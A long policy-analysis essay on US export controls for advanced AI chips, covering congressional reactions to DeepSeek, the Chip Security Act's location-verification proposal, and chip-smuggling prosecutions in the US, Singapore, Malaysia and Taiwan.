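In April, the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reports that Nvidia expected this to cost it $5.5 billion that quarter. No other government action matched a request made after DeepSeek's releases as closely, but the evidence for cause and effect is mostly the order of events. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The restriction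 lasted only three months.

On 16 April the committee published its full report on DeepSeek. The summary in House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) has four main findings:

- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.
- It manipulates its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party.
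- It very probably used distillation, meaning that it trained its model on the output of American ones, without permission.
- It reportedly uses tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that are "currently restricted" from export to China.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. DeepSeek stores user data in China, according to its own privacy policy. On distillation, OpenAI told the committee it had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had broken its terms of use. The evidence on chips was the weakest of the four, because the committee took its figure of 60,000 from SemiAnalysis. That number matches the sum of the estimates in the table above. The claim also referred to chips that were "currently" restricted. The H20 had come under restriction within days of publication, so a chip that DeepSeek bought lawfully in 2024 could count as restricted in April 2025.

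The House Select Committee on the CCP said only that DeepSeek "may have" obtained the chips by circumventing the controls, in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). Moolenaar was less cautious in the same announcement, saying that DeepSeek had reportedly used chips that should never have reached the CCP.

The House Select Committee wanted more money for BIS and rewards for people who report violations, according to the law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025). AMAC, a conservative advocacy group for older Americans, lists another recommendation, that American companies track the end users of advanced chips. This is closer to a chip governance requirement, although a company could track its customers through paperwork alone.

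Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia. They asked for its communications with DeepSeek and, according to the Israeli technology site CTech, the identity of every customer in eleven Asian countries that had bought at least 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia answered publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". The request is a better argument for chip governance than the 60,000 figure, because it shows that two and a half years after the first controls, the lawmakers had to ask the seller where the chips had gone.

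### What the sponsors of chip tracking said

The Chip Security Act followed within a month. Reuters reported on 5 May, in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), that Bill Foster planned a bill on verifying the location of chips, in response to reports of widespread smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version three days later. He argued in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, 2025) that better security would let the United States expand access to its technology. Cotton presented tracking as a way to sell more chips abroad safely, whereas most demands after R1 were to sell fewer.

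The House sponsors introduced their version on 15 May. In Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, their shared explanation was that smugglers were bringing chips into China to power state-controlled AI projects. None of the four lead sponsors mentioned DeepSeek in his quoted statement, even though two of them had led the committee's investigation. The press release mentions DeepSeek in only one sentence, near the end, which notes that the committee's report had highlighted the issue.

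When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican on the Select Committee, introduced a chip-tracking bill with colleagues from both parties, he said that American technology must not power "CCP propaganda machines, like DeepSeek" (Office of Rep. Darin LaHood, *LaHood, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). His office described the bill as a response to evidence that shell companies had potentially moved American chips into China to support software such as DeepSeek's. It was LaHood's second bill responding to the company, after one in February with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

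For the sponsors as a group, smuggling was the reason for the bill, and DeepSeek was an example of where the chips might go. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already proposed security features for AI chips in January 2024, a year before R1. DeepSeek probably helped the sponsors draw attention to the idea, but without the smuggling reports they would have had little argument for tracking chips.

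### The Blackwell report of February 2026

By early 2026 the argument in Washington had moved to H200 sales to China. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January, Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote that Nvidia's staff had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. He used this to argue that Commerce should strictly enforce its ban on military use of H200s, even if doing so stopped all sales to China.

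Moolenaar supported his account with two quotations from Nvidia's records, one about the "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and one giving V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both match the wording of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which had been public for over a year, so they do not show what Nvidia's staff contributed. The letter also stated as fact that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", although the committee had earlier been cautious about the company's hardware.

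The Information, a technology news site, had reported a more serious allegation, that DeepSeek obtained Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200, through smugglers. According to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*, an article on the site Techstrong, the smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could lawfully sell them, waited for server suppliers to inspect them, then took the machines apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said that it had seen no evidence.

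On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official backed the allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, adds that the official expected DeepSeek to claim it had used chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) described the official's statement as confirmation by the US government. But the official was anonymous and would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

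If the account is right, it makes a much stronger case for location verification than the events of 2025 did. No lawful sale could explain a Blackwell in Inner Mongolia. The method The Information described would also defeat a single inspection, since the chips were moved after the inspectors left. Regular pings might reveal the move, or at least show that the chips had stopped responding.

Yet the former officials whom Reuters quoted focused on chip sales to China. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the news showed why exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous. Saif Khan, another former Biden official, said DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how few good chips China could make, and that H200s would be a lifeline. The Trump administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued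 that selling chips to China discouraged Huawei from catching up. The report gave both sides another reason to argue about H200 sales.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's demands also remained broad. In April 2026 it published *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, which also covered distillation. Its recommendations included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require export licences for advanced chips going to countries of concern, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt matching restrictions. DeepSeek had created demand for tighter controls in general, and supporters of chip tracking had to compete with other proposals for that support.

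DeepSeek may also be moving out of reach of any American chip mandate. In September 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors he wanted to train on more Chinese chips. He expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. That timing suggests DeepSeek had not trained its earlier models mainly on Huawei hardware, though it doesn't show which Nvidia chips it had used. A month later, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reported that the two companies were designing future chips together. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips exported under American rules, so it could help locate a Blackwell chip in Inner Mongolia but wouldn't cover Huawei chips there.

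## Do the US smuggling prosecutions make the case for location verification?

The prosecutions make a strong case for checking on chips after export, but a weaker one for relying on pings to do it. In the largest case, smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with fake servers for inspectors to count. A fake server cannot sign a message, so it would have failed a ping test. But in two other cases, agents stopped shipments without any signal from the chips. One group had also declared its chips as adapters, so a location check on declared exports would have done little to catch that group.

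### The five main cases

In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China without licences. The declared recipients were freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but ALX received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China. The paperwork looked valid when the goods left, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, and prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time.

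In November 2025, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four people in a chip-smuggling case involving Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal despite its name. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the group received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s.

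The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. KEDT (2025) reported that the local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who heads an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

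The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, a week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as though for its own use. Company-1 then allegedly had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

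On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling servers to China through third countries with false paperwork (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. That would bear directly on the military argument for the controls, but so far it is only an official's description of the charges.

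| Case | Value given | Chips | Alleged or admitted route | Charges | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | H100s and other GPUs | California to Singapore and Malaysia, then China | Breaking export controls | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | 400 A100s sent, 50 H200s stopped | Florida to Malaysia and Thailand, then China | Export-control, smuggling and money-laundering offences | Four people charged |
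| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Mainly H100s and H200s | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | Smuggling and unlawful exports (Hsu, Hao Global); conspiracy (Yuan, Gong) | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1, at least $510 million of it diverted | B200s, H100s and H200s | US to Taiwan, then Southeast Asia, then China | Conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle and defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
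| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | More than $300 million | US-made GPUs in servers | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, then China | Three counts, including conspiracy to break export controls | Lui arrested and charged |

By 1 December 2026, EconoTimes had counted 14 defendants across five prosecutions. It reported guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, so some of the 2025 charges may have moved past the stage shown in the table.

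### Conflicting totals and the Super Micro plea

Press reports disagree about how much these groups smuggled, mostly because they add up different things. Dennis's total of roughly $974 million for four of the cases has no clear meaning, because it combines $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China, $300 million of servers that Lui allegedly smuggled, Hsu's $160 million (which includes attempts), and $3.89 million of payments to Janford's operators.

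The Super Micro figure is the most problematic. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the Chip Security Act, refers to $2.5 billion "made from smuggled chip sales". In the official account, $2.5 billion is what Company-1 paid for servers. The $510 million figure covers only servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, so it isn't the total value of diverted servers either. Prosecutors describe "massive quantities" going to China over the whole period, but their announcement gives no figure for the rest.

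The Super Micro case has produced a conviction by guilty plea. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) cites the court docket, which shows that Sun entered his plea on 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but the docket is the better authority on when he pleaded. He admitted four counts, one more than prosecutors had announced against each defendant in March. The agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and the court is due to sentence him in September 2027.

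No jury has heard the evidence. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is due in court in May 2027. Sun's plea doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or every detail of the indictment. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

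### How the chips moved

The filings describe similar schemes, in which the buyer was not the real customer, paperwork named a false customer or destination, and shipments usually stopped in a third country. Some of the Gatekeeper shipments, however, allegedly went, or were meant to go, directly from the United States to Hong Kong or mainland China.

The most detailed account of the American end is the *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan, a sworn statement by BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025). It sets out grounds for an arrest, which require much less proof than a conviction. Fox describes a network run from a Hong Kong logistics company and a related technology company in Shenzhen. Its buyers told sellers that the chips were for customers in the US or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented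 company, and the export forms described the chips as "adapters" or "contactor controllers".

On 10 May 2025, investigators received information about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, watched people change the labels. BIS then detained the chips. The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and a member of the network offered $1 million for their return if the network's inspectors could examine them first. Yuan allegedly helped supply the inspectors and agreed to make sure they did not mention China.

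The seller might have noticed warning signs in Hsu's purchases. The Wire China reports from court documents that he ordered 300 circuit boards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s from Lenovo for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 a chip. Fortune Global had wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Ganjei said that Hao Global had virtually no assets. A seller that asked which data centre would house the chips and who was paying would have had reason to stop the sale before the chips needed tracking.

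### Would a location check have raised the alarm?

A chip in a crate cannot respond to a location ping, whether it is in Malaysia or Shenzhen, so a ping rule can catch smuggling only if it sets a date by which the buyer must have the chips running. For example, the rule could require every exporter to register its chips to a named site, and each chip to respond from there within 90 days of delivery.

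In the ALX case, such a rule would probably have worked. The declared recipients were freight companies, which have no obvious use for a data centre's worth of chips. The first missed deadline would have come too late to stop the first shipment, but it could have prevented later ones, since prosecutors allege that the scheme ran from October 2022 to July 2025. A certificate might have worked nearly as well, because a freight company would have had to name a data centre, and someone could have visited the address.

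The Earthmade case looks similar, because the servers allegedly passed through Kuala Lumpur. Since 19 November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia have also needed a licence. A smuggler can lie on a licence application too, but BIS then has a named user to check before the chips leave.

Pings would have been harder to use on Janford's 400 A100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie, a computer-security expert at the Future of Life Institute, on Nvidia documentation showing that the company's processors already contain the encryption key needed for location checks. But the demonstration described in the article used H100s. The older A100 lacks some of the security features that Nvidia introduced with the H100, so a regulator might have had to rely on inspections. Agents stopped the 50 H200s without a ping.

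The Gatekeeper case shows the largest gap in location verification. The Chip Security Act would not cover chips inside the United States, so a chip bought supposedly for an American customer would not enter the system, and nobody would register it for a location check when exporting it as a "contactor controller". Tracking every chip from the factory could close the gap, but would require American data centres to take part. For chips declared as bound for Taiwan or Thailand, a deadline to report their location could have exposed the lie after delivery. The tip about the pallets in New Jersey came before any location check could have exposed them.

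The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended a remedy that more directly addresses the weakness in Hsu's case. It wanted chip companies and their distributors to investigate buyers more thoroughly, and BIS to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. It also recommended software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China.

### The fake servers at Super Micro's customer

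Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China (2026)*, the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for its orders.

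In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the team had seen non-working replicas, and that the real machines were already in China. On 18 December, according to EconoTimes, a camera recorded Sun and others preparing for a Commerce Department inspection by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. Sun then allegedly answered officials' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The Department of Justice describes an "attempt" to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officials believed what they saw.

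A ping would have been much harder to defeat. Servers of this type usually hold eight GPUs, so 2,107 of them would contain almost 17,000 chips, each with its own key. Replicas could not have produced valid signatures for those chips. The real chips could have produced them from China, but their replies would have arrived too late to pass as coming from Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that deliberately slowing a chip's replies would also raise suspicion, because it would widen the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole world.

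Pings could also have raised the alarm before the August 2025 audit. Company-1 had been buying servers since 2024, and if the earlier ones had also gone to China, their missed pings could have stopped the sales before the spring of 2025. For the $510 million of servers that left between late April and mid-May, a 90-day deadline would have raised the alarm at about the same time as the audit.

Company-1 could still have told regulators that the servers were in their boxes waiting for data centre space, and shown them the leases. The scene in the warehouse fitted that story. The House committee's version of the Act allows time to investigate a failed check, so the excuse could have given Company-1 several more months. A rule that stopped further deliveries until earlier chips had responded to a location check would have been more effective, but it would also have delayed honest buyers whose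 data centres were behind schedule.

Someone also has to enforce such a rule. Super Micro's compliance team imposed holds, but senior colleagues allegedly got them removed. If the seller had run the ping system, the same people could have put pressure on whoever read the results. A certificate from the seller would have been even less reliable, because prosecutors allege that a co-founder was part of the scheme.

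Stricter audits could still work. The August audit, as prosecutors describe it, was a count of boxes and labels that the buyer had time to prepare. An inspector who arrived unannounced, chose servers at random and opened them should have recognised a non-working replica. Switching the servers on and checking each chip's signature would be better still. The sample can be modest. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fake, the chance that *n* randomly chosen servers are all genuine is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. If one in ten is fake, checking 29 servers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. Checking one server is enough if all are fake, as prosecutors suggest was roughly the case here.

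An independent audit that tests the hardware can substitute for a ping on the day it takes place. But an operator could ship the servers the following week, as DeepSeek's alleged suppliers did, and the audit would not detect it. Pings have a clear advantage here because repeating a thorough inspection every month at hundreds of sites would be expensive.

### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends a similar division of labour, with a central ping system producing leads and inspectors investigating them. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judged ping-based location verification and physical inspections the most feasible. They found pings more robust than inventory software, inspections by video or mail, and other ways of locating a device. They also judged that pings were cheaper than physical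 inspections and would scale better as the number of chips grew.

CSET recommended introducing this system in stages. Companies would first choose and test their own methods, and BIS could later require whichever worked best or leave the choice open. The Chip Security Act's menu of methods is compatible with that. CSET is more specific than the bill about who is responsible. It wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and to report any chip that is elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The Super Micro allegations are a good argument for this, since the person with most to gain from a sale may outrank the person checking it.

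CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Earlier estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, were lower. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed near major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Even the higher figure is small beside a $2.5 billion order, but it excludes the cost of engineers to update the chips and inspectors to visit sites that don't respond.

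CSET cautiously favours location verification. It thinks verification would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that "significant shortcomings" limit its net value and have received too little attention from policymakers. The prosecutions support both parts of that judgment. A ping system would have given investigators leads in the ALX, Earthmade and Super Micro cases, but the Gatekeeper network could have avoided it by lying at the point of sale.

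### Do the prosecutions show that existing law works?

Opponents of a mandate can cite the same cases as evidence that it is unnecessary. Export-control offences already carry up to 20 years in prison. Investigators found these groups through informants, bank transfers, shipping records and undercover work, and Gatekeeper alone led to the seizure of more than $50 million in GPUs, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The authorities can also follow a suspicious shipment without changing the chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that they had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments. Unlike ping-based verification, these devices can report a location while the chips are still in a crate.

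However, most of the arrests came after the chips were gone, which weakens this argument. Ten months passed between the alleged $510 million diversion and the Super Micro indictment. A prison sentence may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't recover servers already in China. Hidden trackers help only when someone already suspects a shipment, whereas a ping requirement would apply even to buyers nobody suspects.

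The cases also can't be used to estimate how much smuggling the authorities miss. They include only schemes that existing methods found, so they are a poor sample of those that escaped. The same problem affects the case for pings, because smugglers who have avoided informants and bank investigators may also be better at avoiding a location check. Five prosecutions are enough to establish that organised diversion happens, on a scale of at least hundreds of millions of dollars if the allegations are true, but not to estimate what share of it a mandate would stop.

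Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that knowing a chip's location is of little use without knowing who uses it. This objection matters greatly when chips are accessed remotely, but less in these prosecutions, where the alleged offence was moving the hardware itself.

### Who would follow up the alarms?

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into technology can substitute for institutional enforcement. They could not have in these cases, because a missed ping would have alerted BIS to a possible problem in Southeast Asia, but an officer would still have had to go and look.

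BIS has few people to carry out checks. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026, to cover licensing as well as enforcement. Company-1's alleged orders were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. In 2025 BIS had fewer than 200 special agents to cover all controlled exports, including firearms, and a single export control officer based in Singapore handled checks across Southeast Asia. The bureau also relies on other agencies, as it did on the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations in Gatekeeper.

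Supporters see this shortage as a reason for pings, since an early signal would let a small staff choose what to investigate. That is plausible if most alarms point to real smuggling. Suppose a mandate covered 500,000 chips and 1% missed a check each quarter because of faults, moves or network trouble. BIS would have 5,000 missed checks to explain every quarter. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Act to require about ten more employees, so each would have about 500 chips to look into per quarter.

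BIS would have less work if it grouped the alarms by buyer. Ordinary faults should be scattered across many data centres, a few chips at a time, while the chips in a diverted order would stop reporting almost all at once. Nearly 17,000 missing chips registered to one company would stand out even in a quarter with many faults, and a single officer could start with that company's warehouse. A smuggler who moved 400 chips, as Janford's operators allegedly did, would be much easier to overlook.

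## What did the Singapore and Malaysia cases show about chips resold through third countries?

The cases showed how hard it is to follow a chip once a reseller has lied about who will use it. Singapore's police traced servers as far as Malaysia, but more than twenty months after the first arrests they had not said whether the servers went any further. US lawmakers cited Singapore mainly as a reason for country licensing, which requires a US export licence for advanced chips going to a particular country. The cases point at least as strongly to a lack of shared records, and in December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said he had asked the United States for records.

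### The Singapore fraud case

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day, prosecutors charged Alan Wei, chief executive of the technology group Aperia; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national connected with the company Luxuriate Your Life. Two weeks later, prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

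The charges concern what the buyers told their suppliers. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that the authorities thought the servers most likely contained items under US export controls. By July 2026 the police had seized or blocked the sale of about S$56 million in assets, and one bungalow accounted for nearly all of that value.

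Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026 and four companies in July. In November they brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and police allege that Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) counts five people and six companies charged and reports no verdicts. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, the 917 would contain more than 7,300 chips, over three times as many as the cluster on which DeepSeek reported training V3.

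### Why prosecutors charged fraud

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as its Ministry of Home Affairs repeated on 12 November in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It therefore wouldn't prosecute someone just for sending an Nvidia chip to China in breach of American rules, but it would prosecute them for lying to the supplier. Discussing a case of this kind in March 2025, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, cited section 424B of the Penal Code, which carries a sentence of up to 20 years. He said the case was "unrelated" to speculation about US export controls and had begun with an anonymous tip, not a foreign request (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025)).

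"Unrelated" is too strong factually, even if it is legally correct. Suppliers such as Dell ask buyers where their servers are going because they need to know this to obey the American export controls. ThePrint's *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* quotes early charge sheets that accuse the men of falsely promising that the goods would go only to the authorised recipient or end users. Without the controls, suppliers would have had much less reason to ask for that promise.

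Prosecutors who charge fraud shouldn't need to prove that a chip reached China or exceeded an American performance limit. If Aperia had promised to use the 917 servers itself, selling them to someone else would have broken that promise wherever the servers ended up.

Deception may be harder to prove in other transactions. A cloud company in Singapore could honestly be the end user of servers it keeps in a Malaysian data centre, so a shipment to Malaysia doesn't by itself show that anyone lied. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said police had to compare the companies' declarations with records abroad and had asked the United States and the destination countries for information. According to the ministry, Super Micro gave only limited cooperation. Singapore asked American officials for help with the company in July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since that September, but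 says it has received little. This is only Singapore's account. American prosecutors were at some point preparing their own case against people at Super Micro, which may explain their reluctance to share evidence.

### Nvidia's billings in Singapore

Nvidia's billings had drawn suspicion to Singapore before the arrests. The company had reported that 22% of its third-quarter billings went to Singapore, more than to any country except the United States, according to Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026). Nvidia's revenue that quarter, which ended in October 2024, was about $35 billion, so Singapore's share was nearly $8 billion. On 18 February 2025 a Singaporean trade minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

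Both figures can be correct, because the first is based on where Nvidia sends its bills and the second on where it sends its products. If an American cloud company buys $1 billion of chips through its Singapore subsidiary for a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia counts $1 billion of billings in Singapore, although no chips went there. Multinational companies often run their Asian purchasing from Singapore, so a large gap between billings and deliveries is to be expected even when the trade is lawful.

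Neither figure is much use for measuring smuggling. Aperia bought its servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, and Nvidia normally bills the server maker, or the maker's contractor, for the chips inside, so the sales in the fraud case may not be included in the 22%. For the same reason, large shipments of Nvidia chips in other companies' servers could be missing from the minister's figure for products "sold by Nvidia". To find diverted chips, an investigator would need to know where each one was delivered and where it is now, which company accounts don't record.

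### Malaysia's permit rule and seizures

Malaysia began checking whether its own laws had been broken soon after the arrests in Singapore. In April 2025 its police opened an investigation into American allegations that traders were diverting AI chips through the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The police wanted to know whether Malaysia was a transit hub and whether local companies were acting as fronts.

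On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. The announcement by its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), relies on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Under that clause, anyone who knows or suspects that a recipient will misuse an item not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods must give at least 30 days' notice before shipping it. The ministry presented the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports*.

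The rule applies only to chips leaving Malaysia. The country requires no licence to import chips, and its data centres do not have to disclose their end users, as Teoh notes in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

Customs officers have since used the permit rule at least once. On 15 October 2026 they inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of the country's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million. The shipper had declared them as electrical components and had no permit to send them on. The servers had come from one Asian country and were going to another, but customs would not name either. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized 72 servers at the same airport. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI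 chips* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, describes both seizures.

The two seizures total 102 servers, or about 800 chips at eight per server. Super Micro's auditors recorded far more servers at Company-1 (2,107), but customs officers stopped the seized servers before they left. A ping could not have stopped them, because the chips were in crates.

### Taiwan's indictment

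Taiwan treats such shipments as illegal exports. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to the Associated Press article *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. The Associated Press identifies one defendant as an Nvidia manager and two as Super Micro staff, but Super Micro describes those two as former employees.

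The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chip, which American rules ban from sale to China. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China. Of those, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and 8 went through Japan and then Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager, identified only by the surname Chang, the "key figure" because he allegedly authorised the release of the chips. He is not the Super Micro manager of the same name in the American case. Sales of such servers required a strict review, and staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight. Some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and false information to get past these checks. If the allegations are true, the scheme had help from inside both the chip designer and the server maker, so stricter checks by the seller would not have been enough. A location check run by someone else could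 have detected that chips registered to an Indonesian customer were not responding from Indonesia.

Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants. Singapore's fraud offence carries up to 20 years, so a government that doesn't enforce American export controls can still threaten a reseller with a much longer sentence than a government that prosecutes the export itself.

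### What the host governments want

Malaysia has a lot to lose if American chips stop arriving. Teoh reports that data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, nearly 44% of the national total, up from 0.4% in 2021. As Malaysia waited for new American controls in November, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. Chinese demand is also important, since people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

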